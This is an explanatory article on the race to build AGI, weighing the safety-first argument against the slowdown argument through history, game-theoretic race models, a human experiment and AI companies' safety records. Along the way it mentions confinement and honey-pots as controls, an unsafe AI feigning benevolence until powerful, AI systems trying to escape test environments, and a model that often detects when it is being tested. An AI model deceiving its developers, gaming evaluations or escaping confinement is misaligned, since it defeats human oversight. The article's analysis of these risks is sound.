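# The race to build AGI and the argument for developing safety mechanisms first

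## The argument, its terms and its origins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of such systems, requires an AGI to perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. The boundary is vague, and Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a sharp division between AGI and narrower AI is a simplification.

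Companies and states have reason to want AGI, which could do most jobs more cheaply than people do and give its first owner a large economic and military advantage. Some people hold that nobody can stop the resulting competition, so the most useful work is to find and publish ways to keep AGI safe before anyone builds it. Others hold that slowing down is possible and gives safety research the time it needs.

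### Terms

AI research matters more to this dispute than any other intellectual work, because an AI system that can do it can help produce its own successor, which can help produce the next. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It comes in degrees, and it is full only when no human takes part. A self-improving system is an AI system capable of recursive self-improvement.

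The worry is that an AGI might act in ways its developers did not intend, and grow powerful before they could correct it. Money, computers and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so even a system indifferent to people could do them great harm in pursuing its own goals. Researchers disagree about how much time people would have to react. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast a soft takeoff, slow enough for people to keep intervening, with a hard takeoff, in which a system gains effective control of the world within a few years or less.

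A safety mechanism is a technical method that makes an AI system behave as its developers intend, or reliably shows whether it does. Confinement, for instance, means running the system in a closed environment and restricting what it can send out. A honey-pot is something tempting placed where the system has no permission to go, so that an attempt to take it reveals the system's misbehavior. Most mechanisms have a safety cost, which is the speed, money or performance a developer gives up. Confinement, for example, makes a system less useful to its owner.

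Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Restraint is any deliberate choice by one or more developers to develop AI more slowly than they could. It can be a pause, which temporarily stops some or all capability research or training, or pacing, which limits the rate of progress without stopping it.

### The two arguments

The safety-first argument is that restraint is infeasible, so the priority is to have safety mechanisms ready before anyone builds a self-improving system. It has five premises:

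1. Rivalry pushes developers to build a self-improving system and to skimp on safety while they do it.
2. No one can make all of them hold back.
3. Safety is hard or impossible to add after such a system exists.
4. Researchers can find safety mechanisms beforehand.
5. Once researchers have found them, the mechanisms will reach the system that matters.

Premise 3 is the argument's reason for developing safety mechanisms before AGI. Without it, developers could repair faults as they appeared, as they do with most software. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons to doubt that they could. The first AI with humanlike research ability might improve itself faster than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures. An unsafe system might also imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful,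 so good behaviour in early tests would prove little. The first reason depends heavily on how fast the AI improves. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that in a soft takeoff, developers might solve the problems gradually, though they might also face many competing AGIs, with the advantage going to those least constrained by respect for human values.

Premise 5 is in tension with premise 1. A developer who skimps on safety under competitive pressure has the same reason to leave a published mechanism unused, unless its safety cost is low. Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously recommend developing off-the-shelf confinement software that is cheap and easy to install, partly because a project that reached AGI unexpectedly might not have invested much in security. They also fear that a team with such software might feel it had done its duty. They think one careful team would not be enough, because a proposal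 must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm.

The slowdown argument is that developers or governments can and should slow capability progress to give safety work more time. In the same form:

1. Rivalry pushes developers to build a self-improving system and to skimp on safety while they do it. (Shared.)
2. Developers or governments can nevertheless make enough of the field hold back. (Disputed.)
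3. Safety is hard or impossible to add after such a system exists. (Shared.)
4. Researchers can find safety mechanisms beforehand, but they need more time than an unrestrained race would leave them. (Shared, except for the timing.)
5. The extra time will go into safety work, and the resulting mechanisms will reach the system that matters. (The second half is shared.)

The two versions of premise 2, one about *all* developers and the other about *enough* of them, could both be true if a slowdown among the leaders delayed everyone. Whether partial restraint helps is a separate question. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a summary of objections raised by the blogger Scott Alexander. One is that safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would reach AGI first. This objection accepts that advocates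 can slow some developers but denies that the result is safer.

Some opponents of the race go further and reject premise 4 as things stand. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that researchers understand too little about how AI systems work inside to have more than a tiny chance of success. If that is right, neither a slightly earlier start on safety nor a short delay will save anyone. The page suggests stopping instead, which the site describes as "not impossible".

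### Where the argument came from

The idea of a self-improving machine predates the debate over how to respond to it. The British mathematician Good (1966), whose essay later writers often date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

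That proviso matters because Good hoped to get the method of control from the finished machine, whereas the safety-first argument is that the method should exist before the machine is built. He also did not advise delay; the quotation site organism.earth attributes to him the view that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Bill Joy, cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite lesson. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. His remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. According to an article on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, he cited the US government's decision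 to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and he thought that verifying relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

Within months, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and advocated ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* dismissed global relinquishment as "obviously unrealistic". Both replies rely on something like premise 2. But that premise alone does not establish what to do instead of relinquishment, and oversight is different from finding safety mechanisms first.

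Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hughes, a critic of relinquishment, has pointed out a weakness in Joy's precedent. Hughes argues that countries that renounced biological weapons kept peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine development, but that AGI research has no comparably clear line between its safe and dangerous parts.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave a more systematic reason for preferring safety research to restraint. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. Halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. Slowing one down requires a majority, so it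 takes decades and great effort, if it works at all. Speeding up a desirable technology requires only a local strategy. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than bringing about a global political change.

Which strategy could succeed depends, on his account, on facts about AI that nobody gets to choose. He worked through several cases:

- If a rogue system could do damage but not global damage, a majoritarian strategy might suffice. Researchers would copy each other's successes, and a law could require them to report their safety methods.
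- If the first system past some threshold of intelligence settles the outcome for everyone, one project could do the job alone. It would have to succeed on the first try, before anyone else built a system to a lower standard.
- If a single system could destroy humanity whatever the safe systems did, and no safe system could stop people from building more, there would be no way out. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up.

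Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and he planned for the case in which the first system determines the outcome. He did so partly because a plan that assumes slow growth fails catastrophically if a jump comes, while technical work done to prepare for a jump should still be useful if growth is slow.

The classification is helpful, but it makes restraint look harder than it has to be. The number of people who must cooperate in a slowdown depends on how many could otherwise build the system. If the work needs scarce equipment, cooperation from a few suppliers or governments may be enough, which makes a slowdown more like a local strategy. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Branwen, who argued that progress in computer chips relies on a small number of expensive, centralized factories that would be easy to regulate. They also cite Berglas, who proposed restricting hardware but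 later decided that it could not work.

Two years after his chapter, Yudkowsky and colleagues turned the preference for local strategies into a programme for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They responded to Joy's call for global restriction by arguing that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. The institute therefore promoted "Friendly AI", AI with benevolent motivations that remain stable while the system improves itself.

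The difficult part was keeping a system's goals stable. A system that rewrites itself might make a million successive changes to its code, and none of them can be allowed to have a catastrophic effect. A system with good goals should decline to change them. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this hope with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. But the reasoning applies equally to a system with bad goals, which is another reason for premise 3.

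They did not dismiss cooperation, however. The research they wanted to start included work on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race that might be won by "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". The quoted words contain almost all of premise 1.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) first issued their survey as an 82-page MIRI technical report, and the journal version appeared two years later. They judged relinquishment harshly because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect AGI to be an exception. They were not persuaded by the examples offered by McKibben, an advocate of relinquishment. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but neither change was permanent, as China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. The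 pesticide DDT and CFC refrigerants had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not.

They thought governments should try to regulate AGI, despite the obstacles they listed. A single uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits in one country might encourage others to hurry. Developers who regarded the rules as a nuisance might obey only their letter. Secret AGI work would also be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme, although cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that even modest surveillance might notice. They favoured regulation because many technologies have come under international rules and because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios. They also considered it hopeless to try to have AGI abandoned permanently, but evidence for that view does not automatically count against regulation.

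Differential technological progress, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In effect, it combines the slowdown argument with the safety-first argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed it without giving a separate verdict, but they noted that people may not know which progress to speed up. Capability research looks dangerous as long as nobody knows which designs are safe, but one can also argue for doing it early, while primitive tools and hardware keep progress gradual.

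### Three things called a race

The word "race" covers three contests, and good advice for one can be bad advice for another.

In the race to build AGI first, companies or states compete for the advantage of owning it. The front-runner's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. Secrecy helps protect that lead, while safety work that slows development reduces it. People disagree about how much it matters who wins. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats victory for the "good guys" as a second-best outcome. He also finds it hard to worry much about who wins if AI remakes the world and remains aligned, meaning that it keeps to the goals people intended. *If Anyone Builds It* reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. It argues that nobody can yet control such a system, so the winner's good intentions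 would not affect what it did.

In the race to build a *safe* AGI first, a careful group tries to finish ahead of the careless ones. MIRI once planned to do this but changed course because of doubts about the technical difficulty. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one participant argues that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to do so anyway, a group with a method that really worked might be right to go first. Dai replies that a small team working fast and in secret cannot trust its own checks. He points out that cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to examine, and that some of the systems still turned out to be insecure years later.

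The safety-first argument is about the race to finish safety research before anyone builds AGI. Researchers in this race are working against an unknown deadline rather than against each other. They can take part without building a powerful system, and they can publish their results because even a competitor who uses them is helping. The slowdown argument is about the same race, since it can be won either by finishing the research sooner or by delaying AGI.

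### What partial automation does to the deadline

The date depends partly on how much AI research AI systems can do themselves, but a headline percentage is a poor guide to the resulting speedup. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that limits how much faster a task can get when only some of its parts speed up. If a share *h* of the research still needs people and AI does the rest instantly, the work can go at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. The limit is twice as fast if people must still do half the work, ten times if they must do a tenth, and a hundred times if they must do a hundredth.

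Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end. If AI writes nine tenths of a laboratory's code, and coding is half of the research, people still do 55 per cent of the whole, and the laboratory works less than twice as fast as it did without AI. Someone who looked only at the code would overestimate the change, but someone who looked only at the pace could feel too safe, because the last few human tasks limit the speed so much. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about this second mistake.

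Even full automation would not guarantee a loop that sustains itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that each improvement makes AI better at finding further improvements, but that the easiest ones are found first. Progress accelerates only while the first effect outweighs the second. Evidence that a laboratory has such a loop would need to show how much of the work still has to wait for people and whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier to find.

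## How rivalry lowers safety effort in models and experiments

Both arguments start from the premise that rivals skimp on safety. Game theorists have built several models of how this would happen, and two researchers have paid people to play one version of the race. The models all assume that precautions take time. They can show how large the effect would be if that assumption holds, and what would make it larger or smaller. Because they rely on that assumption, they cannot establish that AI companies behave this way.

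### Teams of unequal skill

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

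A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's skill. Let *D* be the front-runner's skill advantage over the runner-up, and *s* the front-runner's safety level. The runner-up then reasons as follows:

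1. To overtake, it has to make up for its lower skill by taking fewer precautions. Its safety level must be below *s* − *D*.
2. If it overtakes, its payoff is just under *s* − *D*, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe.
3. If it stays behind, the front-runner's AI is safe with probability *s*, so its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

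The front-runner's payoff equals its own safety level, so it chooses the highest level at which it still wins. That level is *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

For example, if *D* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up stays behind because its expected payoff is 0.2 if it does and slightly less if it overtakes. If *e* were 1, safety would fall to 0.2. If *e* were 0.2 or less, the front-runner could be completely safe without being overtaken.

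The more skilled team wins in all these cases, so the race does not change who builds the AI. The front-runner gives up safety only to discourage a challenge, and this creates the danger even though no challenge occurs.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random from an even spread between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1). If *µ* is 1, their formula for the average chance of disaster gives these figures:

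| Number of teams | Average gap between the best two | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 82% | 91% |

The maximum skill *µ* matters as much as the number of teams. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so *µ* measures how widely skill varies relative to this penalty. Halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling *µ*. For two teams with an enmity of 1, halving the penalty lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, and halving it again lowers the chance to 23%. For five teams, the chance falls from 83% to 67% and then to 45%.

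These figures give some support to the safety-first argument. Safety mechanisms that slow teams down less help even when the teams remain just as hostile and have no agreement. But the figures also show that a mechanism must slow teams down very little before a crowded race becomes safe, and one that works well but takes a long time to apply might make little difference.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

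Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how the chance of disaster changes when teams know less about skill levels. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, there is no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and 42% if each knows both teams' skills.

A team that knows nothing has little to gain from lowering its safety level. If it lowers the level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 10 points higher. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to choose less safety.

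A team that knows its own skill but not its rivals' takes risks only if its skill is low, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When everyone's skill is public, even a very strong front-runner takes risks if the runner-up is nearly as strong, and close contests are more common than contests in which everyone is weak.

The exceptions occur when enmity is low and skill varies little. Teams that know only their own skill can then be more dangerous than teams that know every team's skill. With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own skill and 42% when they know every team's. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model.

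Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for AI developers to build trust, which would lower enmity, and to reach agreements. The teams in their model also choose their safety levels once and never negotiate. Two developers who want to agree on more safety than either would choose alone will probably each need to know what the other is doing. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the model that developers should keep their progress secret.

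### A catastrophe that everyone shares

In the model above, fear of disaster does some good by keeping the runner-up from overtaking. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear can lose its deterrent effect entirely when a developer is deciding whether to deploy an AGI before its rival does.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other developer. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that the system is unsafe, in which case both developers lose 200. Deploying first has an expected value of −60: 50 from the prize, minus 100 for the possible catastrophe, minus the 10 for deployment. Letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −100. Both are large expected losses, but deploying first is better by 40.

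If the catastrophe were ten times worse, so that each developer would lose 2,000, deploying first would give −960 and waiting would give −1,000. The difference would still be 40. The catastrophe doesn't affect the decision because each developer expects to suffer it whoever deploys.

In general, let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower, and *R* the cost of the catastrophe to each developer. (Tan writes *D* for this cost, which here already stands for the skill advantage.) The two payoffs are:

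- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*R* − *I*
- Following: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*R*

The term with *R* is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*. In the example, this holds for any prize worth more than 20. A developer without a rival would deploy only if the expected result were positive, which requires a prize worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the prize a lone developer would need, but not the prize at which rivals rush.

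The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on what happens when a developer waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If there is even a small chance that the rival waits too, the size of the catastrophe can affect the decision. Suppose that chance is one in ten, and both developers get 0 if nobody deploys. When the catastrophe means a loss of 200, waiting is worth −90 and deploying is still better at −60. When it means a loss of 2,000, waiting is worth −900 and deploying −960, so the developer waits.

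Tan's result therefore relies on the premise that nobody can make all the rivals hold back, so it does not independently support the premise that they skimp on safety. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. By Tan's account, cooperation in that model can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

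Tan also considers developers who think they are more careful than their rivals. In one example, a developer believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With the original cost of 200, deploying first is better by 90 instead of 40, and with a cost of 2,000 it is better by 450. Among developers who believe this, those most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Going first does reduce the danger if the developer is right that its system is safer and right about its rival's intentions. However, the rival may also believe that its own system is safer, and they cannot both be right.

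### If the winner does not take everything

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because an AGI would let its owner dominate every field. But several developers might end up with similar systems and share the market, as happens with most technologies.

Sharing the prize helps in both models, but in Tan's the follower needs a large share. If the follower gets 20% in the example above, the prize value above which rivals rush to deploy rises from 20 to 33. Removing the suicide region requires a share of about 48%, though 25% would be enough if each developer lost only 10 in a catastrophe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity narrows the gap between winning and losing. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster with two teams from 67% to 42%.

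In either case, safety effort depends on what the developers expect while they are still racing. A market with room for five companies does not improve safety if each company expected room for only one.

Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, a policy that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, using two new quantities. The first, *t*, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The second, *d*, is how bad a company considers a donation to those causes compared with a disaster, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as enmity.

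The promise makes losing less painful, since some of the winner's profit goes to causes the loser also values. In the model, it multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). If the companies in the earlier example, with a skill advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, promise half of the prize to causes with a *d* of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28. The front-runner's safety level then rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. A promise of about 65% would make the front-runner completely safe.

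Although the winner gives away half of its prize, its expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to join such a clause as the race gets more dangerous. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies, both would gain from promising the whole prize, as long as *d* was no higher than about 0.4. A front-runner so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway gains nothing, and loses if it cares less about the causes than about its profits.

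A windfall clause is attractive because it doesn't require companies to slow down or let inspectors check their safety work. But in this version the promise takes effect only when every competitor has signed. That removes the temptation to leave the promise to others, but it also lets a single company block the scheme.

It is also unclear whether the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues show that companies rarely want to leave the clause when they learn how skilled their rivals are, because at that stage it still protects them from a disaster. Once a company has safely built a transformative AI, it no longer needs that protection but still owes the payment. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the company might then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

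Tan examines a different remedy, in which a developer must deposit money before deployment and forfeits it if an independent body has not certified the system as safe. For the developer's decision to match what is best for both players, the penalty would have to be twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each of them. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe, though smaller penalties would still discourage deployment somewhat.

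### Races with many rounds

Real developers make decisions about safety repeatedly and sell products along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 unit, while unsafe work costs nothing and is faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). Two rivals split 4 units of sales income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units.

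Unsafe developers run two risks. A disaster may wipe out everything they have earned, with probability *p* if they never take precautions. Buyers may also find out in any round that a product is unsafe and refuse it, so the developer earns nothing from it.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate those doing better, rather than assuming that developers calculate the best strategy. Some always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

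In a short race, the final prize is so large that income from sales hardly matters. Two safe rivals finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe rivals also split it, but they get it *s* times as fast and risk losing it with probability *p*. Developers are better off all being safe than all being unsafe when *p* is more than 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

However, they may not end up safe. Consider a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe rival and an unsafe one. If it works safely, it gets half of the prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. If it works unsafely, it gets the whole prize against the safe rival and half against the unsafe one, and gets there faster, but it might lose the prize in a disaster. Working safely is better only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% at a speed of 1.5. Copying the rival does not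 help, because a developer that falls behind in the first round never catches up.

The effect of regulation depends on where the risk lies:

- Below 33%, unsafe work spreads and leaves developers better off on average, so rules against it do harm.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads although all of them would be better off working safely. Rules that enforce safety help.
- Above 78%, developers are frightened enough to work safely without rules.

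When more than two developers race, unsafe work spreads at even higher levels of risk, because at least one of them is more likely to work unsafely and win.

The 33% figure is doubtful because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race. The results for short races stayed the same when they assumed that a disaster would also hurt the other developers. But if an AI disaster could kill or impoverish people who had no share in the prize, those people would find a risk far below 33% unacceptable, and regulation would be useful over a much wider range.

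In a very long race the problem is reversed. Safe work spreads even when the risk of disaster is small and developers would earn more by moving faster. The prize is so distant that income from sales matters more, and a developer loses that income if buyers catch it being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should then encourage more risk-taking, although this again considers only the developers' interests.

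Another objection to the premise is that safety is good for business, and these results help answer it. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product, and developers have no reason to skip work that pays for itself. The premise is about safety work that does not pay for itself, including precautions that buyers cannot see or do not benefit from, such as checking whether a system only imitates good behaviour.

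The threat of losing customers can protect some of this remaining work, depending on how near the developers think the prize is. The prize that Han and colleagues use is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million, while sales bring in at most 4 per round. Buyers can therefore influence a company that depends on sales much more easily than one that expects to reach AGI soon.

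In the model described so far, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) runs the same race on networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe work became less common on these networks in almost all conditions, but almost nothing changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers. These results are more encouraging for AI in general than for AGI, because a handful of leading laboratories that all compete with one another looks more like the original model.

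### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned this model into a game for pairs of online volunteers. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against another. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

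The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end received another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback depended on the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For someone who had chosen it in every round, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

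Participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90%. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers had also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose unsafe development, but they found no significant effect. A group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development 64% of the time, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

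The rules of the game may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the other player is always safe. A player who is also always safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses unsafe development just once wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs. The risk of a setback is only 10% in the 90% group and 7% in the 60% group, so the expected earnings are about 99 and 103 units, respectively. A single unsafe round raises expected earnings so much in both groups that the maximum risk has little influence on whether to take the first one.

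After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in the simpler analysis. In more detailed analyses, they were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high among participants who had themselves been safe in that previous round.

The claim in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is plausible, but the experiment gives weaker evidence for it. In the raw data, participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. In one analysis, each step that a participant was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen safely, and the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out the participant's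 first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

Volunteers who can earn a few pounds may not behave as companies do. A company has investors, lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, and it can spend months on a decision that participants had two minutes to make. Fernández Domingos and Han mention several of these differences. They also note that a setback in their game hurt only the player who caused it. If participants' choices had endangered other people, they might have been more careful or, if Tan is right, less careful, because holding back would not have protected them from a rival's disaster.

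The experiment can show how people behave in a race, but not whether they would have been safer without one, because every participant had a rival and the competition was equally strong in all three groups. This would still be a problem if the players had been company directors. Unsafe development also paid 2 units a round when both players chose it, compared with 1 when both were safe, so some people might have preferred it even without a prize for coming first.

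## What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

The models and the experiment show how a race could lower safety effort. It is harder to tell whether this has happened at AI companies, because they disclose little about their safety work. An outsider would want to know how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get, how long they have to test a system before release, and what the company has promised to do if its precautions are not ready.

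An outsider would also need to compare those numbers with the size of the rest of the company. If a company doubles its safety researchers but triples its capability researchers, it has a third fewer safety researchers for each capability researcher. Competition attracts investors, and some of their money pays for safety research, so a race can increase the amount of safety work while reducing its share of the company's work.

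### Staff, computing power and testing time

AI companies have no common way of reporting how many people work on safety. One of the few recent figures comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Those engineers would otherwise have built products to sell. The figure is Anthropic's own count, and without a total, readers cannot calculate what share of its staff moved. Security is also only one part of safety work. Anthropic described the move alongside a new tool that blocks its AI systems' attempts to escape their test environments, so such attempts may explain the move better than competition does.

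The best-known figure for computing power devoted to safety comes from a promise by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In July 2023 it said that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised share, and OpenAI published no figures that would confirm or refute this.

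OpenAI's promise also covered only 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so if its total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. Leike's account is good evidence that safety researchers lost out when computers were scarce, but weaker evidence that rivalry between companies was the cause, since product and safety teams would want the same computers even at a company without competitors.

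In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) judged how dangerous a system was partly by what it could do after extra training worth up to 1% of its original training cost, because a thief might give it such training. The company dropped that number from its testing method in 2024 and instead required its testers to match the effort of likely attackers. In a change log attached to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explained that specific methods may become outdated. The new rule could require more testing or less, but outsiders can no longer check the amount against a figure.

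Testing time at OpenAI seems to have fallen. The Decoder's coverage of OpenAI's 2025 policy update mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the tests, reported that testing time had fallen from months to days. In 2024, Anthropic extended the longest allowed gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. The company said that the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public list of its lapses under the old schedule. It finished one round three days late, and in others it omitted some basic techniques for bringing out a system's abilities.

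More time for safety testing helps only if the tests are informative. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organisation that regards AI as a major risk, reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway in 2026. 80,000 Hours blames competition, arguing that a company loses customers, investors and researchers every week it holds back. But OpenAI had also paused its largest training run for some weeks to tighten security, at considerable expense, so its handling of Astra is evidence both for and against premise 1.

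### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Written safety promises are the best-documented part of the record, because companies date them and outsiders can compare the versions. Most appear in frontier safety frameworks, where developers of the most advanced AI systems state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what precautions they will take. These promises bind a company only loosely, because the company can rewrite them.

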